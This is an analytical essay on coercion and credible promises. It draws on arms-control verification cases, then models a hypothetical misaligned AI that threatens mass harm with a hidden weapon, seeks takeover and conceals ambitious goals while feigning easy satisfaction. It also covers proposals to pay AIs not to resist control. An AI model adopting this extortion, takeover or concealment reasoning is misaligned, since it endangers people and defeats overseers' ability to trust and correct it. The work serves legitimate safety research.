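A target can keep some control over the coercer by paying gradually. Suppose the coercer wants 30 and would gain 8 by striking after it collects the money. If the target pays everything at once, the coercer strikes. If the target pays 5 at a time, the coercer has reason to wait as long as it expects more than 8 in further payments. After the fourth payment, 10 is still to come, so it waits. After the fifth, only 5 remains, so it strikes.

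A target that can work this out has no reason to make the fifth payment. The coercer knows this, so it expects nothing after the fourth payment and strikes then, which leaves the target no reason to make the fourth payment either. The same reasoning rules out each earlier payment in turn. Game theorists call this backward induction, and it means that a payment schedule with a known end does not work if both sides are perfectly calculating.

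The schedule can work if nobody knows which payment will be the last. With payments of 5 and a four-in-five chance that another will follow, the coercer always expects 20 more, which is enough to deter it from punishing. The target pays 25 on average, less than the original 30, but never knows whether it has finished paying. Staging then depends on continued demands to prevent punishment, much as the stationary bandit's restraint does.

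A better arrangement is for the coercer to give up part of the means of harm with each payment. A kidnapper with six hostages can release one for each payment, and after the last he has nobody left to threaten. This works only if the coercer can surrender the means of harm in pieces and cannot get them back. It does not work with compromising photographs or computer files, because the coercer can hand them all over and keep copies.

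A target whose concession is continued good behaviour can stop if the coercer cheats, but one that has handed over land or dismantled its weapons does not have that option. *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage* cites research by Andrew Miller on the International Criminal Court, which indicts people for war crimes but has little power to arrest them. Armed groups linked to indicted people at first reduced their attacks on civilians, then returned to the earlier level when the court did not lift the indictments. The groups may have concluded that good behaviour would gain them nothing, or the indictments may have lost their force with time.

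### Guarantors and public promises

The political scientist Barbara Walter proposes third-party guarantees to end civil wars. Rebels who disarm lose their protection against the government, but an outside force can guard both sides during and after disarmament. Pauly objects that this proposal is hard to apply to disputes between states, where there is no authority above a powerful coercer.

A guarantor must be able to stop the coercer or hold something the coercer wants. It also needs a reason to stay involved and enough independence to refuse the coercer's requests. The Qatari account that held Iran's unfrozen oil revenue gave Iran little protection, because Washington could have the money frozen again.

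Without a guarantor, a leader can try to make breaking a promise politically damaging by giving it in public. Audience costs are what a leader loses at home by going back on a public commitment. Political scientists have mostly applied the idea to threats, but *Threats and Assurances in Crisis Bargaining* (Kydd and McManus 2017) models assurances as well. In that model, threats are widely useful because both sides usually prefer a range of settlements to war, and a threat can win a better one. An assurance is necessary only where war would happen without it, either because power is shifting or because the parties place too little value on a compromise.

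The invented bargain over the hills in the previous section is a case of shifting power. After settling for 50 and occupying the hills, the coercer could demand 90. A public promise to stop at 50 would restrain it only if its leader's political penalty for breaking the promise exceeded the 40 to be gained. The larger the shift in power, the larger that penalty has to be.

Kydd and McManus also discuss false assurances, using the Sudetenland crisis of 1938 as an example. That September Hitler told a Berlin crowd that the Sudetenland was his last territorial demand in Europe, and German troops occupied Prague less than six months later. No one in Germany was in a position to punish him for breaking his word. Even where voters can punish a leader for this, some may not want to, because Pauly suggests they may prefer to see the target suffer whether or not it complies.

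Pauly cites evidence that promises produce more cooperation than silence does, even when a coercer could break them without penalty. He also notes that targets look for signs of a coercer's intentions and may ask for further signals when they are unsure. Targets learn more from a promise that carries a penalty if broken, because a coercer that planned to cheat would be less willing to make it.

### Separated demands, spoilers and shared knowledge

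Pauly's remedies address the ways a sincere coercer can end up punishing a compliant target. The first is to attach a separate punishment to each demand, as with the split sanctions described earlier. This also gives the target evidence that the coercer is sincere, because the coercer has to rank its demands and disappoint the groups at home that wanted theirs included. A government that only wants a pretext for punishment has little reason to do this.

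The second remedy addresses spoilers, the allies or domestic rivals who could keep punishing the target after a deal. A coercer can win them over, compensate them or keep them out of the negotiations until it has a deal. Pauly thinks temporary exclusion can be enough, since a bargain is easier to prevent than to undo. But a bargain can still be undone, as when the United States left its 2015 agreement with Iran in 2018 after a change of president.

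The third remedy is for the coercer to reveal to the target what it already knows. A suspect is more willing to confess to a crime the police can prove, because confessing doesn't make things worse. In the same way, a government that fears the reaction to its secret weapons programme can admit to the parts the coercer has already found.

But when a coercer shares what it knows, it also shows the target how much it can leave out. Pauly finds that Iraq's admissions during the 1990s consistently matched what its leaders thought their opponents had already discovered, and that those opponents never considered the admissions sufficient.

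### Why absence is hard to show

A coercer can show that it has a weapon by producing it or using it once. To show that it has none left, it would have to open every place where a weapon could be and convince the target that there were no others. Better conduct by the coercer does not solve this problem, because an honest coercer can look exactly like one that has kept a copy.

Suppose a coercer has surrendered a weapon, and the target thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that it kept a second copy. A search finds such a copy 60 per cent of the time and never raises a false alarm. Out of 100 such coercers, 50 have a copy, and the search detects 30 of them. The other 20 pass the search, along with the 50 that have no copy. So 20 of the 70 that pass, or about 29 per cent, still have a copy.

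Further searches help only if each has a new chance of finding the copy. Suppose a search finds a copy 60 per cent of the time because a quarter of the possible hiding places are closed to searchers, and they find a copy in the other places 80 per cent of the time. Repeating the search then reduces the doubt much less than it would if every place were open.

| Clean searches | Chance of a second copy, with a fresh 60% chance of finding it each time | Chance of a second copy, with a quarter of the places closed |
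|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 29% | 29% |
| 2 | 14% | 22% |
| 3 | 6% | 20% |

In the last column, the chance never falls below 20 per cent, however many searches follow. The starting belief also matters. A target that began at 90 per cent, perhaps because it had caught the coercer lying before, would still be at 78 per cent after the first clean search.

A target may also think the coercer hides weapons so well that a search would almost never find them. A search that finds nothing then barely changes its estimate of whether the coercer has any. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, report that American intelligence agencies concluded in 2002, almost entirely on presumption, that Iraq was still pursuing banned weapons. Iraq had successfully concealed its programmes before, so the agencies were not surprised to lack direct evidence.

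The two sides can sometimes reach a deal even if some doubt remains. In the first section's example, the target faced a harm of 100 with probability 0.9 if it refused. If it knew that no copy remained, and that the coercer had no other way to hurt it, it would pay up to 90. With a 29 per cent chance of a copy that the coercer would certainly use, it would pay up to 61. That is about a third less, and the deal fails only if the coercer insists on more than 61.

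### When the coercer can rebuild

Even a perfect search shows only that the target has no weapon on that day, and the target may still know how to build one. Coe and Vaynman note that Iraq dismantled its weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War but kept the trained people who could restart them, and planned to do so once sanctions ended.

Monitoring therefore has to continue and be good enough to deter rebuilding. Coe and Vaynman model a state that can secretly invest in arms each year while the other side watches. The state loses the benefits of the agreement if the other side detects the investment or if the investment succeeds, because the new weapon then becomes known.

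To illustrate their condition with invented numbers, suppose a year of secret work costs 2 and has a one-in-five chance of success. Success is worth 100 more to the state than being caught, and the benefits of the agreement are worth 40. Ignoring interest, cheating brings 0.2 × 100 − 2 = 18 on average. If monitors detect an unsuccessful effort with probability t, the expected loss of benefits is 40 × (0.2 + 0.8t). This loss exceeds the gain once t is above about 31 per cent. If the chance of success rises to three in ten and nothing else changes, t has to be above 57 per cent.

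A weapon that can be rebuilt quickly needs much closer monitoring than one that takes years to rebuild. Size and appearance also matter. Coe and Vaynman expect warships to be easier to limit than cyber weapons of similar importance, because warships are large and look unlike anything civilian.

A coercer may also stop short of building the weapon. Pauly describes Tristan Volpe's work on states that bargain by threatening to build nuclear weapons. These states need enough capability to make the threat serious, but too much makes their promise not to build the weapons hard to believe.

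### Why openness can be dangerous

Coe and Vaynman argue that if monitoring had no side effects, the parties could always find a level of openness that supported a deal. But inspectors checking whether the weapon exists may also learn where to strike. An agreement therefore has to allow enough openness to reassure the monitoring side without endangering the monitored side, and sometimes no level of openness does both.

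Iraq in the 1990s is the main example. The office that had concealed Iraq's weapons programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, so inspectors who interviewed its staff would have learned how he was protected. His palaces were large enough to hide serious weapons work, but he also lived in them. Meanwhile, the United States was helping his domestic opponents, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Saddam obstructed the inspections that most endangered him, and American officials took this as evidence that he had weapons to hide.

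Some scholars hold that no inspection could have proved that Iraq had stopped. Coe and Vaynman reply that enough inspectors could have watched every possible site, and that the Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the 2003 invasion, did so at modest cost. But the group worked after the invaders had removed Iraq's government. Its success shows that a thorough search was physically possible, and that a government might have to give up a great deal to permit one.

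The great powers faced a milder form of the problem between the world wars. They could limit large warships by treaty without inspections because the ships took years to build in open yards, where spies could count them. They reached no such agreement on armies or aircraft because civilian factories and conscripts could quickly be put to military use. Inspections might have made an agreement possible, but Britain feared they would reveal how low its military stocks had fallen.

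Careful design can sometimes let inspectors check compliance without exposing other secrets. In the early 1980s the United States proposed that American and Soviet inspectors be free to visit any missile site at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually decided they could not accept it either, because it would open their factories to Soviet spies. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles allowed far narrower inspections. At one production plant, a sensor showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of other missiles. Both sides accepted that some violations might escape notice.

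Coe and Vaynman draw on internal documents from several periods, so the trade-off is hard to dismiss as a diplomatic excuse. But it may not be the whole explanation. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that domestic political upheaval, such as a change of leader or social unrest, can make arms control possible. States that had expected to be deceived may then take a calculated risk on an agreement with intensive verification.

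These studies concern governments that limit their own arms, often under pressure, but the reasoning extends to a coercer that threatens with a hidden weapon. If the coercer reveals the weapon's location to prove that it will give the weapon up, the target may destroy or seize it without paying. If the coercer reveals nothing, the target cannot tell whether the surrender of one device ends the danger. Exchanging payment for surrender in small, matched steps would help protect the coercer from losing the weapon unpaid, but the target still could not tell when the danger had ended as long as it did not know how many steps there should be.

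A neutral inspector could in principle avoid the trade-off by seeing everything and reporting only whether the coercer had complied. Coe and Vaynman point out that both sides would have to trust the inspector's ability and impartiality, so the target would have to trust the inspector instead of the coercer.

### South Africa's declaration and the Soviet biological programme

South Africa joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991 and then declared its nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert such material to weapons. The inspectors had to establish that the declared material existed and that South Africa had left nothing out. The second task, called checking completeness, corresponds to looking for a second copy.

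By then South Africa had dismantled a small nuclear arsenal, which its declaration did not mention. Pauly found in archival research that its leaders had planned to conceal their past weapons work from the agency. President F. W. de Klerk disclosed the arsenal to parliament only in March 1993, saying that the country had completed six devices and begun a seventh.

The agency could check much of the story through accounting, because the plant that made the highly enriched uranium, the scarce material in the weapons, had kept records of its operation. Inspectors worked through years of those records and compared the material that went in with what came out. Their first calculations did not match the declaration, and they had to investigate the difference before they could accept that the declared amounts were consistent with what the plant could have made.

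After de Klerk's speech, the agency added weapons specialists to its team. They visited the former weapons sites, questioned people who had worked there and examined the surviving records of the dismantling. The government had agreed to let inspectors visit any site if they could give a reason. South Africa had destroyed many of the weapons documents before the announcement, which limited what anyone could check. The agency found no sign that the declaration was incomplete, but this did not prove that nothing remained.

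The Soviet biological programme had no comparable check. The Soviet Union was among the original sponsors of the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975. The treaty banned an entire class of weapons but created no inspectorate and required no declaration of past stocks. A government that suspected a violation could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

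Soviet leaders expanded their programme after signing, partly through a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 an outbreak of anthrax near a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk killed at least 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and outsiders could not enter the laboratory to test the claim. Much firmer evidence came in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain.

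Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, acknowledged the programme in 1992, and Russia agreed with Britain and the United States to exchange visits. Western teams saw some of the civilian sites, but the visits ended in the mid-1990s without access to the main military ones. The records would also have been harder to use than South Africa's. Enriched uranium is made in a few large plants and can be accounted for by weight, whereas biological laboratories use much the same equipment and materials for medicine as for weapons.

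The IAEA had advantages partly because South Africa wanted to be believed, while the Soviet leadership did not share that wish when its programme was running. Willingness to open sites and records is some evidence of compliance, since a government with something to hide has more reason to refuse. But South Africa cooperated for more than a year while concealing its weapons history, and Iraq refused access partly to protect its leader's life.

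### Which devices suit which coercer

A hidden weapon more easily undermines a promise to stop when the promise relies on removing the means of harm than when it relies on a penalty for using them. For example, an exchange of hostages can deter a coercer from using a copy of the weapon that the target never finds.

| Device | Repeat player | One-time actor | Holder of a hidden weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
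| Reputation for restraint | Works if later targets hear of breaches | No effect | Discourages visible breaches, but not keeping a copy |
| Encompassing interest | Limits each demand on a target it lives off, without ending the demands | No effect | Limits the damage, but gives a reason to keep the weapon |
| Exchanged hostages or secrets | Works if the hostage is worth more to the coercer than a breach | Works on the same condition | Can deter use even if a copy remains |
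| Payment in stages | Works while enough is still to come | Fails near the last payment unless the means of harm runs out too | Fails near the last payment, because a copy may remain |
| Third-party guarantor | Works if strong and independent of the coercer | Works on the same condition | Can punish use, but needs full access to confirm absence |
| Public promise | Works if an audience would punish a breach | Weak if the coercer will not face that audience again | Can deter open use, but not secret keeping |
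| Separated demands | Give relief for each concession | Give relief if the coercer is sincere | Leave the doubt about the weapon in place |
| Control of spoilers | Stops allies and rivals at home from punishing | Works while the coercer stays in control | Has to cover everyone who could hold a copy |
| Shared knowledge | Makes it safer for the target to confess | Makes it safer if the coercer is sincere | Little help, because it is the target that lacks knowledge |

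## The argument that an AI with open-ended aims cannot promise to stop

A coercer with one target, a hidden weapon and no later victims could make little use of reputation, staged payment or a guarantor. Some AI safety writers fear that a misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, could be in that position. The argument that such an AI could not credibly promise to stop has six steps.

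1. A misaligned AI controls a means of killing very many people, such as an engineered pathogen, and nobody else knows where it is or how many copies exist.
2. The AI threatens to use it unless people hand over resources or control, such as money, computing power or authority over a laboratory.
3. Its aims are open-ended, so every further unit of resources or control serves them.
4. Each concession strengthens the AI or weakens its targets, which makes the next demand harder to resist.
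5. The targets foresee this and expect the demands to continue until they have little left to give.
6. They therefore have less reason to meet the first demand than if a coercer with limited wants had made the same threat.

The conclusion only compares two threats that are equally harmful and credible. People facing an AI that always wants more may still do best to yield, and refusing may not be safe.

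### Where the argument comes from

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies the bargaining model of war to AI systems with roughly human abilities. He expects their goals to conflict with human ones, partly because almost any goal is easier to reach with more power, resources and freedom from interference (instrumental convergence). He also thinks such systems could probably carry out cyberattacks and chemical or biological terrorism. But the weapons in his account are not hidden, and he is mainly concerned that a rising power will reopen a bargain once it has grown stronger.

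Goldstein identifies two disputes in which a concession would itself shift power. An AI might demand the right to improve its own abilities, and even a limited right would make it somewhat stronger. People might demand an off-switch, and an AI that accepted one would become weaker. He sees no obvious compromise over self-improvement and expects an off-switch to be unusually hard to agree on.

*Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on how threats work, describes a fictional AI that needs internet access to take over the world. It tells an engineer, Bob, to connect it, and threatens that if he refuses, it will look for another way and kill him once it succeeds. Connecting it would be an extreme case of a concession that weakens the target, because the AI would then have nothing left to ask of Bob. The essay describes the threat as probably not credible, since after a takeover the AI would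 no longer have a reason to harm him.

*Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) examines whether an AI would keep wanting more power. It considers the objection that a moderate amount usually serves a goal as well as an extreme amount, and that an AI might gain more by specialising. The paper replies that an AI not confined to one body could keep using extra resources to process information and act on the world, so extreme amounts of power would serve many open-ended goals better than moderate ones.

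This reasoning applies to AIs with open-ended goals, and it is less clear how likely such AIs are. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defends a version of instrumental convergence but makes almost no claim about how much more likely an agent is to choose more power over less. It also does not argue that the goals of real AI systems will resemble random draws from all possible goals. Companies choose what to train for, even if they don't fully control the result.

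### When a second threat is worth making

Suppose an AI has already received one concession and is considering another threat. In this invented example, the threat would succeed with probability 0.8 and bring a gain of 10. If it failed, the people threatened might find the weapon or shut the AI down, which would be a loss of 30 for the AI.

An AI that always wants more expects 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = +2 from a second threat, so it makes the threat. An AI that already has enough gains nothing from success and still risks the loss, so it expects −6 and stops. An AI whose aims have no sharp limit also stops if the second gain is worth less than 7.5 to it, because 0.8 × 7.5 equals the expected loss of 6.

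Open-ended aims are also not enough to make an AI keep making demands. If the chance of success were 0.7, the AI that always wants more would expect 7 − 9 = −2 from a second threat, so it would stop too. Its promise to stop is hard to believe because the first concession may raise its chance of success. At 0.9, it expects +6 from a second threat, while the AI that has enough still expects −3. People who can concede something without becoming easier to threaten therefore have a partial answer to the argument, even if the AI's wants have no limit.

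An AI with limited wants may still make demands for the sake of security. Suppose it has everything it wants, worth 100 to it, but thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that people will take it away. Control of the power grid would reduce that chance to 2 per cent, which is worth 8. A threat to obtain the grid is then worth 0.8 × 8 − 6 = +0.4. After that the AI has at most 2 more to gain from security, so it should stop. But people who have lost the power grid have more reason to fight back, and if their hostility raises the risk to 10 per cent again, another demand makes sense for the same reason.

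*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models a related motive. Its misaligned agent risks being shut down and can remove that risk by confronting humans. If the agent is sufficiently far-sighted, it almost always does so at some point. This result comes from a simplified model, and its extension to more realistic settings is only a conjecture. The result suggests that a coercer may have reason to continue even if it needs no more resources, as long as its target can still shut it down.

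### Reasons to doubt an AI's promise

People would find it hard to check whether an AI's wants had a limit. Developers adjust an AI through training until it performs well, rather than writing its goals into it line by line. Goldstein notes that they have little insight into how it will pursue its goals or act in unfamiliar situations.

In the earlier example, the first demand was 30 and the expected loss from refusing was 90, so complying made sense if the coercer was less than two-thirds likely to return. If the first concession raises the loss from a second demand from 90 to 300, whether people meet that demand or refuse it, they should comply with the first only if the coercer is less than one-fifth likely to return. They may therefore refuse an AI that would have stopped.

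An AI's promise may also not bind its replacement, since developers can retrain a system or release a successor with different goals. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* raises a similar problem for people who want an AI to keep a bargain, and notes that a deal with one chat session or persona might not bind the others. A threat could also outlast the AI that made it. In Bob's case, the AI might claim that a later version of itself would carry out the threat even if he destroyed the current one.

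Copies also make it hard for an AI to promise to stop. A company can run many instances of an AI from one set of weights, the numbers that training produces. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a paper on paying AIs to cooperate, points out that instances might care about one another's gains as much as their own, or not at all. If they don't care, one instance's promise leaves the others free to make their own demands. If they care equally, one promise might cover them all, but a single hidden copy could renew the threat.

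Goldstein puts most weight on fast growth in power. More data and computing power tend to make AI systems more capable, some abilities may appear suddenly, and AIs may help to improve other AIs. He illustrates the effect with two rounds of bargaining. The winner of a war in the first round takes everything in both, but if the first round is peaceful, each side's odds of winning a war may change before the second.

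In an invented example, people and an AI divide 100 in each of two rounds, and a war destroys a fifth of what the winner gets. People have a 90 per cent chance of beating the AI in the first round but only a 10 per cent chance in the second. Fighting now is worth 0.9 × 160 = 144 to them. If they don't fight, the AI can let them have all of the first 100. In the second round, the AI could expect 0.9 × 80 = 72 from war, so people can get at most 28. Peace gives them at most 128, so they fight. A binding deal that gave them 160 and the AI 40 would have been better for both, since the AI expects only 16 from war.

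If the AI's chance of winning rose only to 40 per cent, people could get at least 148 from peace, provided the AI let them have the whole first round. Goldstein therefore recommends limiting the growth of AI capabilities. He considers sudden jumps especially dangerous, partly because Fearon found that states can often reach bargains when power shifts gradually. A cap would help make an AI's promise believable, but someone other than the AI would have to enforce it.

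There may also be no clear stopping places. Soldiers can halt at a river or a coastline because each side expects the other to recognise it. Goldstein argues that AIs and humans may lack such shared landmarks for limiting a war, since an AI may have no cities, civilians or territory. Demands could have the same problem, because a limit on how much computing power the AI will demand is less obvious than a shoreline, and people might not be able to tell when the AI had crossed it.

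Finally, the AI may face only one decisive encounter. If its first threat gave it lasting control, it would not need later targets to trust it, so a reputation for restraint would have little value. But an AI that expected to deal with other powerful AIs or several governments would have some reason to care about its record.

### Inspectable code and the cost of sparing people

Software has an advantage over a human blackmailer because another party can in principle read it. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players gains by cheating whatever the other does, yet both do better if neither cheats than if both do. If computer programs play the game and can read each other's code, a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself can make cooperation stable, because anyone who altered their copy to cheat would lose the other's cooperation.

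*Factors of extortion scenarios* finds no equally clear solution for threats. If a coercer can read in the target's code that the target will always refuse, it has nothing to gain by threatening. But if the coercer first commits itself to carrying out the threat, a target that reads this commitment may give in. Either side could therefore benefit if both get better at predicting each other.

Code could also make the promise to stop easier to believe, for example by deleting the weapon's design once the target complies and blocking any further demand. This would help the coercer more than the target, because the target would meet a larger demand if it could read the code and see that the promise was binding. It would meet a still larger one if the same code made the threat certain to be carried out if it refused.

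*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) argues that giving AI agents the ability to commit themselves can solve problems of trust but also makes extortion more effective, as when a ransomware hacker can guarantee to restore a victim's data. Commitments may also be credible only if no human can intervene, which gives people a reason to hand decisions over to AIs. Rivals might then rush to commit first and make promises that cannot all be kept.

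Today's leading AI systems do not fit the idea of readable code well. Their behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers, and someone who can see them all may still be unable to predict what the system will do. The AI would also have to prove that the code it showed was the code it would run, that no other copy existed and that nobody would retrain it later. Showing the target its code could also reveal the AI's weaknesses, much as arms inspectors may learn where to strike.

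A powerful AI might predict people well while they could not predict it. *Factors of extortion scenarios* reports an argument that this helps the worse predictor, because the better one can see that the other's commitments are genuine. People might be able to show an AI that they would never give in, while the AI could not show them that it would stop. A commitment never to give in would protect people only from an AI that made threats for gain, since one that could win a fight might attack them anyway.

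The promise is also easier to believe because the AI gains little by killing Bob once he has connected it to the internet. If it eventually controlled the resources of many planets, keeping people alive would take up a tiny part of them. For the same reason, it would gain little by carrying out the threat after a takeover it had achieved without him.

Early on, though, the share would be much larger. Even at the density of Bangladesh, about 1,300 people per square kilometre, 8 billion people would need roughly a twentieth of the world's ice-free land, not counting farmland. Survivors might also build a rival AI. And an AI could use few resources to keep its promise not to kill, yet still take everything else.

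### Thompson's model of a predatory superintelligence

The economist Henry Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, gives a more detailed argument for restraint. He imagines a superintelligence that is far more capable than any human, gives no weight to human welfare and wants a resource that people own. In his example the resource is zinc, which the superintelligence needs to make paperclips. It can trade for the zinc or steal it, and stealing is more profitable if nobody punishes the theft.

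Thompson starts with the easiest case for humans, in which governments can still impose sanctions. They will sanction an AI that steals if they would lose less from the sanction than from the theft, and an AI that expects this will trade instead. He then removes the sanctions but adds rival superintelligences. If the local AI steals everything, people move some of their production to a rival's territory, so a patient AI takes only part of what they produce.

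In his next case, people cannot escape. The AI can steal everything once and get S, but then gets only s in each later period because people have little reason to go on producing. Or it can tax them and get T each time, a sum between S and s. If it values the next period at a fraction δ of the present one, taxing is at least as good when

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

Suppose S is 100, T is 40 and s is 10. Taxing gives the AI 60 less today and 30 more in every later period, so it is the better choice if δ is above two-thirds. Thompson expects a superintelligence to meet this condition easily because it can be backed up and has no natural lifespan. Like Olson's stationary bandit, it may even accept limits such as a fixed tax schedule, because people who trust those limits produce more.

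In his last case, the AI has only one opportunity to take the zinc. People produce just enough to live on, so there is little to steal. The AI can leave them alone or pay in advance for zinc they will produce later. If leaving them alone is worth 30 to the AI and immediate trade is worth 50, it pays in advance as long as it values delayed trade at least three-fifths as much as immediate trade. He concludes that full predation can happen only if sanctions, escape and patience all fail.

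The model is a serious objection to the view that great power and misaligned goals are enough for catastrophe. But like Olson's theory, it is more reassuring about destruction than about renewed demands, because the superintelligence in it never stops taxing its subjects.

Its optimistic conclusion also depends on the AI valuing what people produce. Thompson argues that even a superintelligence better at everything would leave mundane work to humans and use its own capacity for harder problems. That may be true, but people use land and energy that the AI could put to other uses. Suppose it could use seized land to produce 50 in each later period without human help. Then s is 50, which exceeds a tax of 40 in every period, so the AI does better by stealing however patient it is.

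Thompson suggests that if the AI had no use for human output, people might pay it to limit the harm it caused. They would need to offer something it could not easily take. His one-encounter case also leaves out the coercion this argument concerns, a threat to kill people unless they produce more. In that case, the AI can steal from people, trade with them or ignore them. If it could also make that threat, withholding production might no longer protect them.

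### Paying an AI that wants little

Both sides generally have reason to settle because they lose by fighting, and Goldstein notes that most conflicts don't end in violence. He suggests trade between humans and AIs, with property and contract rights for AIs, so that both sides would lose more by fighting. If open-ended aims are the problem, developers could also try to build AIs that small payments would satisfy.

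Forethought recommends training AIs to be risk-averse about resources, so that they would choose $40 for certain over an even chance of $100 or nothing. If such an AI were misaligned, it would prefer a modest payment it would probably receive to a risky attempt to seize control. A risk-neutral AI, which cares only about the average amount it expects to get, would demand far more. With a 50 per cent chance of taking over the universe, it would reject any offer worth less on average than half the universe.

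The proposal uses a formula in which wealth of w dollars gives the AI satisfaction of 1 − e^(−0.01w). Satisfaction rises quickly at first but never exceeds 1. Suppose a rebellion has a 50 per cent chance of bringing unlimited wealth and otherwise leaves the AI with nothing. The AI believes there is a 51 per cent chance that people will pay it for cooperating. Cooperation is the better choice only if the payment would give the AI satisfaction above 50/51, or about 0.98, which takes about $394.

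| AI's belief that people will pay | Offer needed for the risk-averse AI | Offer needed for the risk-neutral AI |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | $81 | 56% of the universe |
| 75% | $110 | 67% of the universe |
| 60% | $179 | 83% of the universe |
| 51% | $394 | 98% of the universe |
| 50% or less | No amount | No amount |

A payment also gives a risk-averse AI a reason to stop. Once it has $394, it has 98 per cent of the satisfaction that any amount of money could give it, so it would risk losing that in a bid for everything only if its chance of success was above 98 per cent. A risk-neutral AI that held half the universe would take the same risk if its chance was above 50 per cent. The risk-averse AI's promise to stop is therefore much easier to believe.

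The proposal has limits, several of which Forethought acknowledges. An AI that was almost certain to win would still rebel. Training can use only small gambles, and risk aversion learned from them may not carry over to a chance of taking over the world. An AI that was too risk-averse might also steal small sums whenever theft was nearly certain to succeed, leaving people with many small thefts instead of one large demand.

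Forethought also considers the security motive, in which a risk-averse AI might seize control to prevent disasters for whatever it values. The paper answers that such an AI would value softening a disaster almost as much as preventing it, and could use its payments to do so, for example by making a few paperclips early. This answer works if money can partly protect what the AI fears losing, but it works less well if the AI's main aim is never to be switched off.

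Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* makes a related proposal for AIs that already have some easily satisfied unintended wants, such as a high score on each task. Developers would find a guaranteed reward that the AI values about as much as a 99 per cent chance of its favourite outcome among those they could provide. They would give it that reward unless they caught it undermining their control. In theory, the AI would try to take over only if its chance of success exceeded 0.99 times its confidence that the rewards would continue. If the AI were 80 per cent confident, the threshold would be about 79 per cent.

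This protection fails if the AI also has ambitious aims that it doesn't reveal. Redwood Research gives the example of an AI whose motivation is 90 per cent easy to satisfy and 10 per cent ambitious. Once developers satisfy the easy motives, the ambitious ones may direct most of its behaviour. An AI seeking long-term power would also have reason to present itself as easily satisfied.

In all these deals, people are the ones who have to make a believable promise. They can switch an AI off, retrain it and control most of what it sees, so they are the stronger party and keep the means to harm it. Forethought notes that users and developers will probably make AIs many fake offers, and that a later society might not honour old debts. In Transformer, the law professor Peter Salib adds that an AI that admits to being misaligned gives its developers a reason to modify it or keep it out of use. It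 is like a government that fears punishment for disclosing a secret weapons programme.

The suggested remedies are ones a human coercer might use. Companies could pay AIs reliably over a long period, set up a legally bound trust to act on the AIs' behalf, or give genuine offers a label that they never use in tests. Small payments help because an AI can see that people have little to gain by withholding them. But the label works only if developers stop using it to deceive, and Transformer points out that a broader ban on lying to AIs would rule out many safety tests.

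### When yielding pays without assurance

Pauly's concession gamble might seem to apply fully here. If the harm is 1,000 and the chance of suffering it after refusal is 0.9, as in the earlier example, a single demand of 30 is worth meeting even if the AI will probably strike afterwards.

The calculation changes if people expect to eventually lose control of everything. If they value that loss at 800, complying is better than refusing only when the chance of harm afterwards is below 0.1. If they think permanent loss of control is as bad as the threatened harm, they lose 1,000 by complying, more than the 900 they expect to lose by refusing. How bad people think it would be to live under such an AI can therefore matter more than the size of the weapon.

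But people can decide on each demand as it comes. Suppose they accept a loss of 30 now to gain time, and have a 50 per cent chance of finding and destroying the weapon before the next demand. If they fail, they refuse that demand and face the original expected loss of 900. Their total expected loss is 30 + 450 = 480, compared with 900 if they refuse now. Even if the concession cut their chance of finding the weapon to 5 per cent, the total would be 885. So if the AI doesn't strike in the meantime, people have good reason to meet a small first demand from an AI they don't trust.

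The case for refusing is stronger if yielding would invite threats from others, and *Factors of extortion scenarios* notes that a target of several extortionists may be unable to satisfy them all. If many AIs could obtain similar weapons, a known habit of giving in to gain time could make threats common. An AI would have less reason to make a threat if it could predict a firm refusal.

The chance that refusing leads to the harm may also be lower than 0.9. An AI that still relied on people to run power stations and make computer chips would damage itself by killing them. Keeping the weapon hidden makes the threat harder to believe, but an AI that revealed enough to prove the weapon exists might help people find it.

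### Whether a stronger AI would bargain

An AI that could take what it wanted would have little need to threaten anyone. Goldstein therefore limits his argument to systems of roughly human power. He compares a far stronger AI to people stepping on ant-hills, where the costs of conflict are too small for bargaining theory to matter. Forethought and Redwood Research likewise expect payments to fail with an AI that is nearly certain of victory. Thompson's superintelligence shows restraint even at that level of power, but it does so to preserve its income and doesn't need anyone's agreement.

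Coercion is therefore more likely from an AI strong enough to do great harm but not sure of winning outright. People's doubts about its promise to stop lower the chance of winning at which it does better by attacking. Suppose everything they control is worth 100 to the AI, and it loses 10 by attacking, whether or not it wins. People would hand over 60 if they believed the promise, but only 40 if they doubted it. The AI does better by attacking believers if its chance of winning is above 70 per cent, and doubters if it is above 50 per cent. An AI with a 60 per cent chance would settle with people who believed its promise and attack people who did not.

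## Experiments with people and with language models

The arguments so far rely on the assumption that people who doubt a coercer's promise to stop will be less willing to give in. Cebul and colleagues tested this in March 2018 with an online survey of 1,028 Americans, meant to be nationally representative. They registered their predictions before collecting answers.

### A demand for the Diaoyu Islands

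Respondents read a story set in 2025 in which China demands that the United States recognise Chinese sovereignty over the Diaoyu Islands. Japan administers the islands and calls them the Senkakus. The fictional Chinese leader says he looks forward to peaceful relations but threatens "active measures" if Washington refuses. American security experts in the story explain that China would provoke US forces in the East China Sea to make them leave the region.

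Two details varied at random between respondents. The experts said that either China or the United States had military superiority in the region. Respondents also read that China and Vietnam had settled a dispute in 2020 by dividing the Paracel Islands, and that China had either kept to that deal ever since or recently pressed Vietnam for more.

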